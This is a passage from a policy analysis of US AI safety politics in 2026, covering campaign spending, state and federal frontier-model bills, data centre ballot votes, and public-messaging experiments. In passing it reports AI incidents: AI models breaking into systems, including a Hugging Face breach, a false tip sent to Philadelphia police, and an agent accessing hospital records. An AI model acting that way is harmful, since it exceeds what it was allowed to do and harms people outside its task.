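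The best explanation may be that opponents had fewer arguments against protecting children. When senators discussed AI agents, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that slowing down would help China, though Ruben Gallego doubted that China would let such systems operate without controls. It is hard to argue that keeping 14-year-olds away from companion chatbots would make the US lose a technological race.

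The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. California passed its law on the most capable models mostly because of dangers that hadn't yet materialised, and did so within weeks of its companion chatbot law. Lawmakers have also had less time to respond to the Hugging Face breach, which happened less than five months ago, whereas the chatbot law came a year after Garcia's lawsuit.

### What would be a real test

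A fair test of the warning-shot theory would need a publicly visible accident in which a product already in use harmed people outside the company. A hospital, a bank's customers or the police would report it before the developer could prepare an explanation. The AI's own actions would have to be the main cause, because if a criminal had used AI as a tool, people might blame the criminal and draw no conclusion about whether companies can control their models.

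Pollsters would need to repeat an existing question within days of an accident and again about six months later to distinguish a lasting change from a brief scare. Annenberg could go back to people it interviewed before July 2026. It would also help to compare places where people heard different amounts about the accident, as Mehic did with Swedish districts after Chernobyl. Pollsters could make a small comparison of this kind between Philadelphia and other places, since its residents probably heard more about the false tip than people elsewhere did.

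The test of legal change is whether a stalled bill passes because legislators who had opposed it change their votes. New bills and hearings are weaker evidence, since politicians can easily produce both. The 1962 drug law passed about three months after the thalidomide story broke, and the Oil Pollution Act passed 17 months after the Exxon Valdez spill, so Congress's inaction by December 2026 doesn't yet count against the theory. It would count against the theory if a visible and serious accident left opinion unchanged and no stalled bill had moved after about 18 months.

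## Which factors predict the politics of AI safety regulation

The AI incidents of 2026 have not led to a federal law on "frontier" models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. But accidents were only one influence on the public response to earlier technologies. If the other influences also matter for AI, each gives a testable prediction about AI politics. In this section, AI safety regulation means rules to prevent severe harm from frontier models, not rules on jobs, copyright, children or data centres.

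| Factor | AI's position | Prediction | Events up to December 2026 | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal benefit | Half of US adults use chatbots; data centres offer their neighbours little | People oppose the buildings more effectively than the products | Voters restricted data centres almost everywhere they could; chatbot use had kept growing | Fairly strong |
| Dread | A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction | Congress deals with catastrophic risk before everyday costs | Before the election, electricity bills were the likelier subject of a law | Weak, and against |
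| Trusted champions | None | Companies' promises don't end demands for a law | Stricter bills followed a voluntary agreement | Moderate |
| Accidents | Several, mostly invisible to the public | A visible, serious one gets a stalled bill passed within about 18 months | New bills, but no federal law | Too early to judge |
| Early rules | Laws in the EU and some states | Concern falls once rules take effect | American concern stayed level | Weak, and against |
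| Veto points | Many over buildings, few over models | Local opponents stop buildings but not models | Towns barred data centres; companies kept releasing models | Fairly strong |
| Who pays and who gains | A few firms pay; everyone gains a little | Firms block federal rules until voters care | No federal law, but firms failed to override state laws | Moderate |

Anyone writing these predictions in December 2026 already knows much of the outcome, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence for a factor than a wrong one is against it. The prediction based on dread is the most clearly wrong. Dread helps explain what frightens people about AI, but not how Congress responds.

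### Who pays and who gains

In the 1970s and 1980s, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that the politics of a policy depend on how widely its costs and benefits are spread. When a few firms bear the cost and the benefit is spread thinly over everyone, the firms usually win, because each has a lot to lose and can pay lobbyists, while an ordinary citizen gains too little to get involved.

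Such laws do sometimes pass, and Wilson called the process entrepreneurial politics. Someone has to make the public care, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published a book in 1965 accusing American carmakers of neglecting safety. General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologise before a Senate committee, and Congress passed a car safety law in 1966. Kefauver's drug law passed in much the same way, after the thalidomide story broke.

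AI safety regulation fits this description well because its costs would fall on a handful of developers, while nobody would notice receiving its benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe. Wilson's account therefore predicts that AI companies will outspend their opponents and block federal rules while few voters are paying attention, but that their spending will have much less influence once voters care.

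### What the campaign money bought

Most of the money came through super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

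Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI network Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy. In 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars supporting friendly candidates in both parties and punishing unfriendly ones. The AI network's main target was Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on frontier models and was running for Congress. Sledge calculates that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections, including $21.3 million on Bores's race.

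| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | – | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | – | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
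| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |

Neither network had a strong record in these five races. Leading the Future got the result it wanted in two of four, and Public First in one of three. Even Bores's defeat achieved little for the industry, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The industry's behaviour after the primaries is better evidence for Wilson than the results are. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had $34 million left but had spent only $7.4 million on the general election. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews used the industry's support for her opponent against her, calling her "Data Center Darline".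 *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) also reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

But the elections are a poor test of whether voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans lost regardless of which network backed them, so Graham might have lost even without the industry's money. Groups promoting AI had also spent more on Republicans ($18.5 million) than on Democrats ($11 million), according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

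Wilson's account also fails to predict who paid for the other side. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one on Bores, although the supposed beneficiaries of regulation are too scattered to organise. Much of Public First's support came from Anthropic, which the rules would cover. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's leaders may sincerely want rules, or they may expect rules to burden their rivals more. Either way, the regulated firms didn't act as a bloc.

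### The states acted first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks. A year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

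New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither law lets the state refuse permission for a model.

The industry responded mainly by seeking preemption, a national law that overrides state ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Another attempt failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president can't cancel a state law by order.

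In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter, three-year ban on state AI laws. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

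By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier models, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
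|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main difference | No binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing a model | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

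Some of the shift may reflect who is writing the bills rather than a change of mind. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. Preemption probably helped attract Republicans to the original, and Democrats who expect to control Congress in January have less reason to offer it. The SAFE AI Act is some evidence against this explanation, since it is the strictest of the three bills and has a Republican backer.

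The European Union went further and acted earlier. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses such as hiring. Wilson's account helps explain why Europe moved first, because most of the companies that would bear the costs are American. France, which has its own leading developer, Mistral, did try to soften the rules on models.

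Britain has no equivalent law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but in office it postponed the bill while stressing economic growth and alignment with the United States. Wilson's account does not explain the delay, because Britain has few large developers of its own to object.

### Why a popular idea has not become a federal law

About two-thirds of Americans, and in some polls more, want stricter regulation of AI. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports an October survey of 2,980 people in which 76% said the government was doing too little, including 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users.

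AI came last of 13 issues in a September poll of what voters cared about, so a member of Congress risks few votes by ignoring the 76% who answered "too little". The figure also combines different views about what the government should do, since someone who wants licences for frontier models and someone who wants only a ban on fake videos can both give that answer.

American lawmaking then gives opponents many chances to stop a bill. Committees have to release it, party leaders have to schedule a vote, and in the Senate most bills need 60 votes out of 100. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, members of both parties seemed close to introducing an AI safety bill in early September (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*),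 but the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The president can stop a bill too, and overriding his veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push the new Congress towards light regulation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would welcome this result, but Democrats would indeed need many Republican votes to override a veto.

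The White House has offered an alternative to legislation. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In September six companies signed a "morally binding" agreement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) on independent audits and internal controls. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

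Voluntary audits could weaken the case for a law by making the problem look solved, but so far they haven't satisfied campaigners. Two weeks before the agreement, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of stronger state laws, none of which the agreement provides.

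Low salience and the number of veto points probably explain most of the delay in regulating AI. Timing may explain some of it, since the worst AI incidents happened only last summer and the oil pollution law took more than a year to follow the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But timing can't explain all of it, because the public wanted more regulation well before those incidents.

### Where opponents can say no

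Veto points helped opponents of nuclear plants and GM crops because companies needed permission for each reactor or crop. A company needs no town or state permit to release an AI model. In Washington, veto points mostly help the AI industry, whose allies can use them to block laws.

Data centres are the exception because they usually need local permission. Wilson's account suggests their politics should also differ, since their burdens fall mainly on a small number of neighbours, who have strong reason to organise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that data centres lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures about them in November 2026. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, counts ten states that held such votes, while Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts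 thirteen.

Local restrictions have succeeded far more often than statewide moratoria, or temporary bans:

| Place | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Ohio cities and villages | Charter amendments against very large data centres | All passed, several with more than 70% of the vote |
| Maine | Statewide moratorium | The legislature passed one in April 2026, but the governor vetoed it; her elected successor has called for a pause |
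| Georgia | Statewide pause on construction | The governor-elect called for one during the campaign |
| Texas | Moratorium until the legislature can pass restrictions | The governor-elect urged her opponent, the sitting governor, to impose one |

Ruddock also reports that Georgia's Democrats gained control of the state commission that regulates electricity companies after a campaign in which utility bills were a major issue. The commission may matter more than a moratorium because it can influence who pays for the new power stations and lines that data centres need.

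A local veto has limits, though. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, describes a small township that voted 4 to 1 against rezoning land for a data centre. The developer sued, and the township settled rather than keep fighting a much richer opponent. A company that loses a vote in Ohio can also look for land in the Dakotas or abroad, and its customers won't notice the difference, whereas Shoreham's owners couldn't move a finished reactor off Long Island. To slow AI itself, opponents would have to win in most places with enough cheap power.

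Courts can help either side. The Justice Department can challenge state laws and developers can challenge towns, but families have also used lawsuits to pressure chatbot companies. So far no court has stopped an AI model the way German administrative courts stopped reactors, because AI models have no licence for a judge to suspend. The MONITOR Act would require approval for each model, and opponents could then challenge that approval in court.

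### Do power bills and jobs help or crowd out safety?

Anger about data centres could help AI safety regulation by making politicians pay attention to AI, or crowd it out by giving them an easier problem to fix. If it crowds out safety regulation, we would expect bills on frontier models to have stalled or weakened as the anger grew.

Before the election, there were signs that concern about data centres was crowding out AI safety. In late September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. Many of the candidates who campaigned against data centres talked about the cost of living, and a law that makes a company pay for its own power lines doesn't make its models safer.

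After the election, however, the safety bills got stronger. The two strictest appeared about a month after voters rejected data centres across the country. Those votes may not have caused the stronger bills, since the summer's incidents and the coming change of control in Congress could also explain the timing. But the sequence is hard to reconcile with crowding out.

The two causes also share some supporters. Gradient Flow describes environmentalists, labour campaigners, social conservatives and AI safety advocates who all want to slow AI down, for different reasons. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez combined the issues in a bill that would halt data centre construction until Congress passes AI safeguards. The bill has not passed. Such an alliance might not last if opponents of data centres were offered a good deal on electricity prices. Microsoft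 expected to pay about $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 to Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people. Money on that scale could satisfy some opponents without any change to an AI model.

Anger about jobs is harder to assess because towns can't act on it the way they can refuse a building. They have no vote on the software that a distant employer uses to replace local clerks. If job losses mount, voters will have to turn to state legislatures or Congress, where the issue could compete with safety for legislators' time much more directly than zoning does.

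On balance, local anger seems to have helped AI safety regulation by making it risky for politicians to defend AI, but it has had little visible influence on what the safety bills contain.

### What the old cases lack

AI differs from the earlier technologies in ways that could make all these comparisons misleading. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, mostly from weapons and arms control. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, experts disagree about the risk, and it changes quickly. Hatz replies that an imperfect analogy can still supply useful concepts, warnings and bold proposals. That is a good defence of borrowing ideas from nuclear history but a weaker defence of basing forecasts on it, because forecasting depends on the same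 causes having similar effects.

Rivalry with China lets AI companies argue that regulation could hand a dangerous technology to an adversary, an argument GM seed companies never had. In one model that Hatz describes, which combines features of an arms race and a patent race, the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched. Senators of both parties have said they worry about falling behind. But nuclear power also developed during a superpower rivalry, and Atoms for Peace was partly an attempt to compete for influence with the Soviet Union. Fear of China also hasn't stopped the Trump administration from asking to examine models before their release.

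AI's many uses make it hard to accept or reject as a whole. People can welcome its help in finding new drugs, vote against a data centre and keep their children off companion chatbots. Genetic engineering is a partial precedent, since Europeans accepted insulin made with it but rejected genetically modified (GM) foods such as tomatoes. Wide use of AI could still change the politics over time. A rule that only makes developers publish safety plans costs a few firms money, but one that delays better models would also cost the businesses that depend on them. Developers would then have allies across the economy in opposing the rule, much as GM seed companies had the support of American farmers.

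Like AI developers who warn of danger, Paul Berg and other biologists raised concerns about their own field when they called for a pause in gene splicing. But Berg's group postponed the experiments, while AI companies mostly continue development. According to Gradient Flow, the argument that "this technology may be dangerous, so we must build it faster" persuades hardly anyone outside the industry. No nuclear utility warned its neighbours that reactors might end humanity, so it is hard to predict from history how the public will respond when a company gives such a warning.

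A developer's warnings also don't reliably predict which laws it will support. According to Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), Altman called for regulation before Congress in 2023 and dropped the call two years later. Anthropic helped finance the campaign for stronger safeguards, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that a draft the company circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim favours strict rules, however, and a company might offer a modest bill because it thinks nothing stronger can pass.

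Of these differences, speed weakens the analogy most, because it is the only one without even a rough precedent. A reactor took about a decade to build and then ran for decades, so its opponents could still succeed after years of defeats. German campaigners got their first phase-out law 27 years after they occupied Wyhl. If a campaign for an AI law took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT, it would succeed in 2049. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, and by then companies will probably have replaced the models its drafters had in mind.

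Politics has sped up as well. In May 2025 the House voted to suspend state AI laws for ten years, and 19 months later none of the main federal proposals would override the stronger state laws. Historical patterns that took decades to appear, such as the recovery of support for nuclear power or the gradual acceptance of embryo research, may therefore be of little use for predicting the politics of AI. The findings about veto points should hold up better, because a veto can be quick. A town council can refuse a permit in one evening.

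## What AI companies and safety advocates can do with this evidence

Most of the historical evidence comes from other industries and slower disputes, so any advice drawn from it for AI is uncertain. *Technology Case Studies Update* (Anthis, 2019) reviews Mohorčich's histories of nuclear power and GM food and a third history on biofuels, all written for the Sentience Institute, a think tank. Each history suggested strategies for promoting a new technology, but the strategies overlapped very little, which Anthis says makes them less robust. For example, biofuels failed because they never became as cheap as their backers expected, but GM food did not have that problem. The safest advice concerns factors that mattered in several disputes and that a company or campaign can control.

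### Six steps for companies

| Step | Factor it rests on | Evidence | A company that did it, or the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents promptly | Accidents | Moderate | Cruise withheld information and lost its permits |
| Avoid reassurance that may have to be withdrawn | Accidents, trust | Moderate | Anthropic withdrew its first explanation of its models' break-ins |
| Offer benefits people can see and share | Perceived benefit | Fairly strong for seeing, weak for sharing | Zeneca sold its GM tomato paste 20% cheaper |
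| Let outsiders check | Trusted champions | Moderate | Anthropic agreed to an investigation by METR |
| Pay local costs | Veto points | Weak | Microsoft expected to pay one village $19.6 million in property taxes in 2026 |
| Support rules before an accident | Early rules | Weak as reassurance | Anthropic backed a campaign for stronger rules; OpenAI's president backed one for light rules |

Reporting incidents promptly mainly protects the company that does it. Companies should tell the people affected first, since the Philadelphia police seem to have minded the delay more than the false tip. But Anthropic was slow to notice the tip, and a company can't keep a promise to report quickly unless its monitoring catches incidents. A company that reports more than its rivals also looks more dangerous, which is a good reason to require all of them to report by law.

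Officials at Three Mile Island and British ministers during the beef scare did lasting damage with confident statements that turned out to be wrong. An AI company can avoid this by saying what it hasn't established yet. Anthropic could have done that in July 2026 instead of giving an explanation of its models' break-ins that it later withdrew. The correction hasn't visibly harmed Anthropic, so the evidence that such mistakes do lasting damage comes from utilities and governments rather than AI companies.

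People also need to notice the benefits for themselves. In the summer of 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious played an optimistic script about AI to groups of conservatives and liberals. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, advises developers to show their tools solving real problems and to be open about the downsides.

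Sharing the benefits is harder. Many Americans think AI helps them a little and harms everyone else, so a better chatbot may not improve their view of the industry. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports that in June Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders both proposed giving the public equity stakes in AI companies, and that Sam Altman went to Washington to discuss the idea. None of the earlier cases tests whether owning a stake makes people more accepting.

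The evidence for independent checks is stronger. Salk's vaccine trial carried more weight because Thomas Francis ran the evaluation, while the Atomic Energy Commission lost trust partly because it promoted the industry it regulated. The charity that backed Salk's vaccine also paid for the trial, so taking a company's money doesn't automatically discredit an auditor. Who chooses the auditors and what they may publish matter more. AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but the public will have little reason to believe them if they can't publish findings that a company dislikes.

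Companies have an obvious motive to pay local costs. According to the same essay, more than 800 community groups are organising against data centres in 49 states, and opposition stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Payments could win over some neighbours, since people who favour a local data centre mostly mention jobs and tax revenue. But promises may not be enough. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, flyers promised residents hundreds of millions of dollars in investment and well-paid careers from a $165 billion project, and a candidate for local office still ran against it. Payments to the host town also don't address the objections of people who oppose new data centres anywhere.

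Early rules have rarely calmed the public, so a company that supports them for that reason will probably be disappointed. The better reasons to support them are that a good rule may prevent an accident, and that a company that already has a workable rule to follow is less exposed to whatever an angry legislature passes after one.

### Is this just public relations?

Some campaigners suspect that companies use safety work to look responsible while they build more powerful models, a practice known as "safetywashing". In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, compares AI companies to oil companies that lied about fossil fuels. He thinks campaigners should not trust the industry or let it set the narrative.

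The objection has some historical support. The gene-splicing guidelines that scientists had asked for probably helped make a law look unnecessary. But voluntary steps don't always have this effect, since the bills in Congress got stricter after the White House's agreement with AI companies.

A company's motives are hard to know, but outsiders can often find out what its lobbyists ask for. A company that publishes its incidents and also supports a law requiring such reports makes it harder for itself to stop publishing them. But if it cites its published incidents as proof that no law is needed, the campaigners are right about it. By this standard, Anthropic's record is mixed, because it helped fund the campaign for stronger safeguards but also circulated a draft bill that Hashim considers too weak.

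### Having a bill ready

Advocates can have a bill ready for legislators before an accident happens, as Kefauver did before the thalidomide story broke.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* adds two more recent examples. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misused Facebook data, California legislators passed a privacy law within a week because campaigners were about to put a stricter version to voters. About twenty states have since copied it. In Britain, a coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, and the Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the harm she had suffered. The essay also acknowledges that Covid-19 produced little lasting reform, because political attention moved on before governments had put many changes in place.

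The bill also has to be workable. The same essay describes a British AI bill that experts criticised for loose, emotive definitions. According to *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk*, which compares earlier systems of regulation, legislators don't need to understand the technology in detail. It found that regulation worked where people could see the harm and believed in the tools for dealing with it.

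An experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation suggests the same thing. It gave some of its 1,200 American participants one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI, written to evoke fear, hope or a mixture. The fearful article raised perceived risk most, increasing the share who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%. But all three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts, and believing that regulation would work seemed to matter even more than being afraid. The experiment used only one article per emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

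Engagious found much the same doubts in its groups. Conservatives, who distrusted bureaucracy, were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Advocates can answer both conservatives and liberals with a bill that specifies who tests a model, by when, and what happens if it fails.

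### What to warn people about

In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab, a British research group, sought funding to test which warnings about AI move people to act. Almost nobody had run such experiments at the time. Several teams have since done so, and most of their results suggest that extinction is a poor subject to open with.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most groups.

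This method forces people to choose between messages, so it shows which ones they prefer but not whether any would lead them to act. The focus groups suggest that this difference matters, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a trial that came closer to measuring action. In March 2026, Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. More than a quarter signed a real petition.

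| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the scale is relative, so the 14 for extinction doesn't mean 14% of readers were willing to act. Jobs did much worse than in the American test. The countries, dates and questions all differed, but the focus groups suggest a plausible reason, which is that people can worry about a subject without thinking a petition would help.

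Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present-day harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe, and headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce that concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention, which a survey of individuals can't measure.

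Warnings of catastrophe can also work on legislators. With a team of three, the campaign group ControlAI used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. Campaigners can ask legislators for an hour of their time, much longer than the few seconds most people spend on a message.

Engagious' results suggest that describing a real incident may make catastrophic AI risk more believable than citing warnings from industry leaders. In late July 2026, the firm used a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take the risk seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and the danger, which had sounded like conjecture, became plausible to both liberals and conservatives. But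 Engagious had no control group and changed other parts of the script too, so the break-in may not explain all of the change.

Most of these participants had still not heard of the break-in weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. This helps explain why AI ranked so low among voters' concerns that September, and suggests that advocates could achieve something just by telling people about past incidents.

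Telling people "transformative AI" will arrive sooner seems to achieve less. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who gave people forecasts of its arrival ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made them slightly more worried about their jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets.

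### Allies and messengers

PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues from this contrast that AI safety groups should work with people who have more immediate complaints. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a related argument in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*. She thinks attempts to change government policy will fail unless people see AI as affecting their material lives.

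Others in AI safety think a broad coalition would be a mistake. The researcher Anton Leicht, quoted by Transformer, expects a mass movement to confuse the debate with misguided proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, fears that people who understand the problem poorly would take over, and gives the dispute about data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that experts underestimate the public. But she admits that a shared goal unites the varied groups in the climate movement, and that AI's critics don't have one.

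Groups with different goals may still be able to support the same bill. In July, Engagious' participants supported six measures, including government testing, incident reports, a "kill switch" and more local say over data centres, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A trade union could want companies to report incidents without believing that AI might cause human extinction. Unions could also connect a person's fear of losing a job to a political demand, a connection that was missing in the focus groups.

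Messengers from outside the AI field should help too, because conservatives were unimpressed by warnings from people who sell AI. The most credible champions of earlier technologies had little to gain from sales or could show a visible result. Police officers who have received a false tip, or a hospital whose records an AI agent has accessed, would fit that description better than a researcher making a forecast. *Messages, frames and messengers* points out that AI safety has no equivalent of Climate Outreach, a British body that tests messages and trains trusted people to use them. The evidence that the choice of messenger matters is moderate at best, and changing the supposed source of a leaflet about GM yoghurt made very little difference.

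### Keeping both parties

Once one American party adopts a cause, the other may turn against it, as happened with climate change. AI had not become a strongly polarising issue by March 2026, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026). They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why. Shawn Patterson Jr. of the Annenberg Public Policy Center says in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse* that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue".

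That may be changing. Democrats are now the more worried party, and only one of the three main frontier bills has a Republican backer. With Democrats about to take control of Congress, advocates will be tempted to write a bill that suits only Democrats. It would probably still need Republican votes in the Senate, and it could give Republican voters a reason to dislike a rule that most of them currently want.

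The message tests suggest how to appeal to conservatives without changing the bill. Trippenbach and colleagues found that warnings about AI and weapons of mass destruction did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Engagious found that conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

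### What protests can achieve

In 2023, a researcher who had joined several AI protests investigated whether campaigns like Europe's GM protests could bring about an American pause in AI development. After studying the GM protests for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians, the researcher concluded that such campaigns might succeed, because even small GM protests had attracted a lot of press coverage and the campaigners had beaten a rich industry. The researcher advised protesters to blame identifiable companies for an injustice rather than argue about probabilities, to seek allies such as artists, and to consider disrupting prominent AI events, but not to sabotage chip production. The advice for AI rests on only about ten more hours of reading, and much has changed since 2023.

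| The study's view in 2023 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pause had no clear political allies | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passes safeguards |
| AI firms probably lobbied no harder than biotechnology firms once had | AI super PACs had spent $79 million on one election |
| No AI event had mobilised the public | Children's deaths had helped to produce a state law, and break-ins had prompted federal bills |
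| American states were unlikely to push one another towards stricter rules | New York had followed California, and the main federal bills would leave stronger state laws alone |

The advice to find allies has held up well. The advice about injustice is less certain, because messages about inequality were among the least persuasive in the American test, though they did best among people aged 25 to 34. The study made no recommendations about planning permission for data centres, where opponents have since had most of their success.

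Its cautious support for disruption is the hardest part to judge, because the experimental results conflict. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two studies in which people saw disruptive climate activists as more immoral than moderate ones and supported the disruptive group less. *Don't associate AI safety with activism* cites six experiments in which extreme protests reduced support for the movement.

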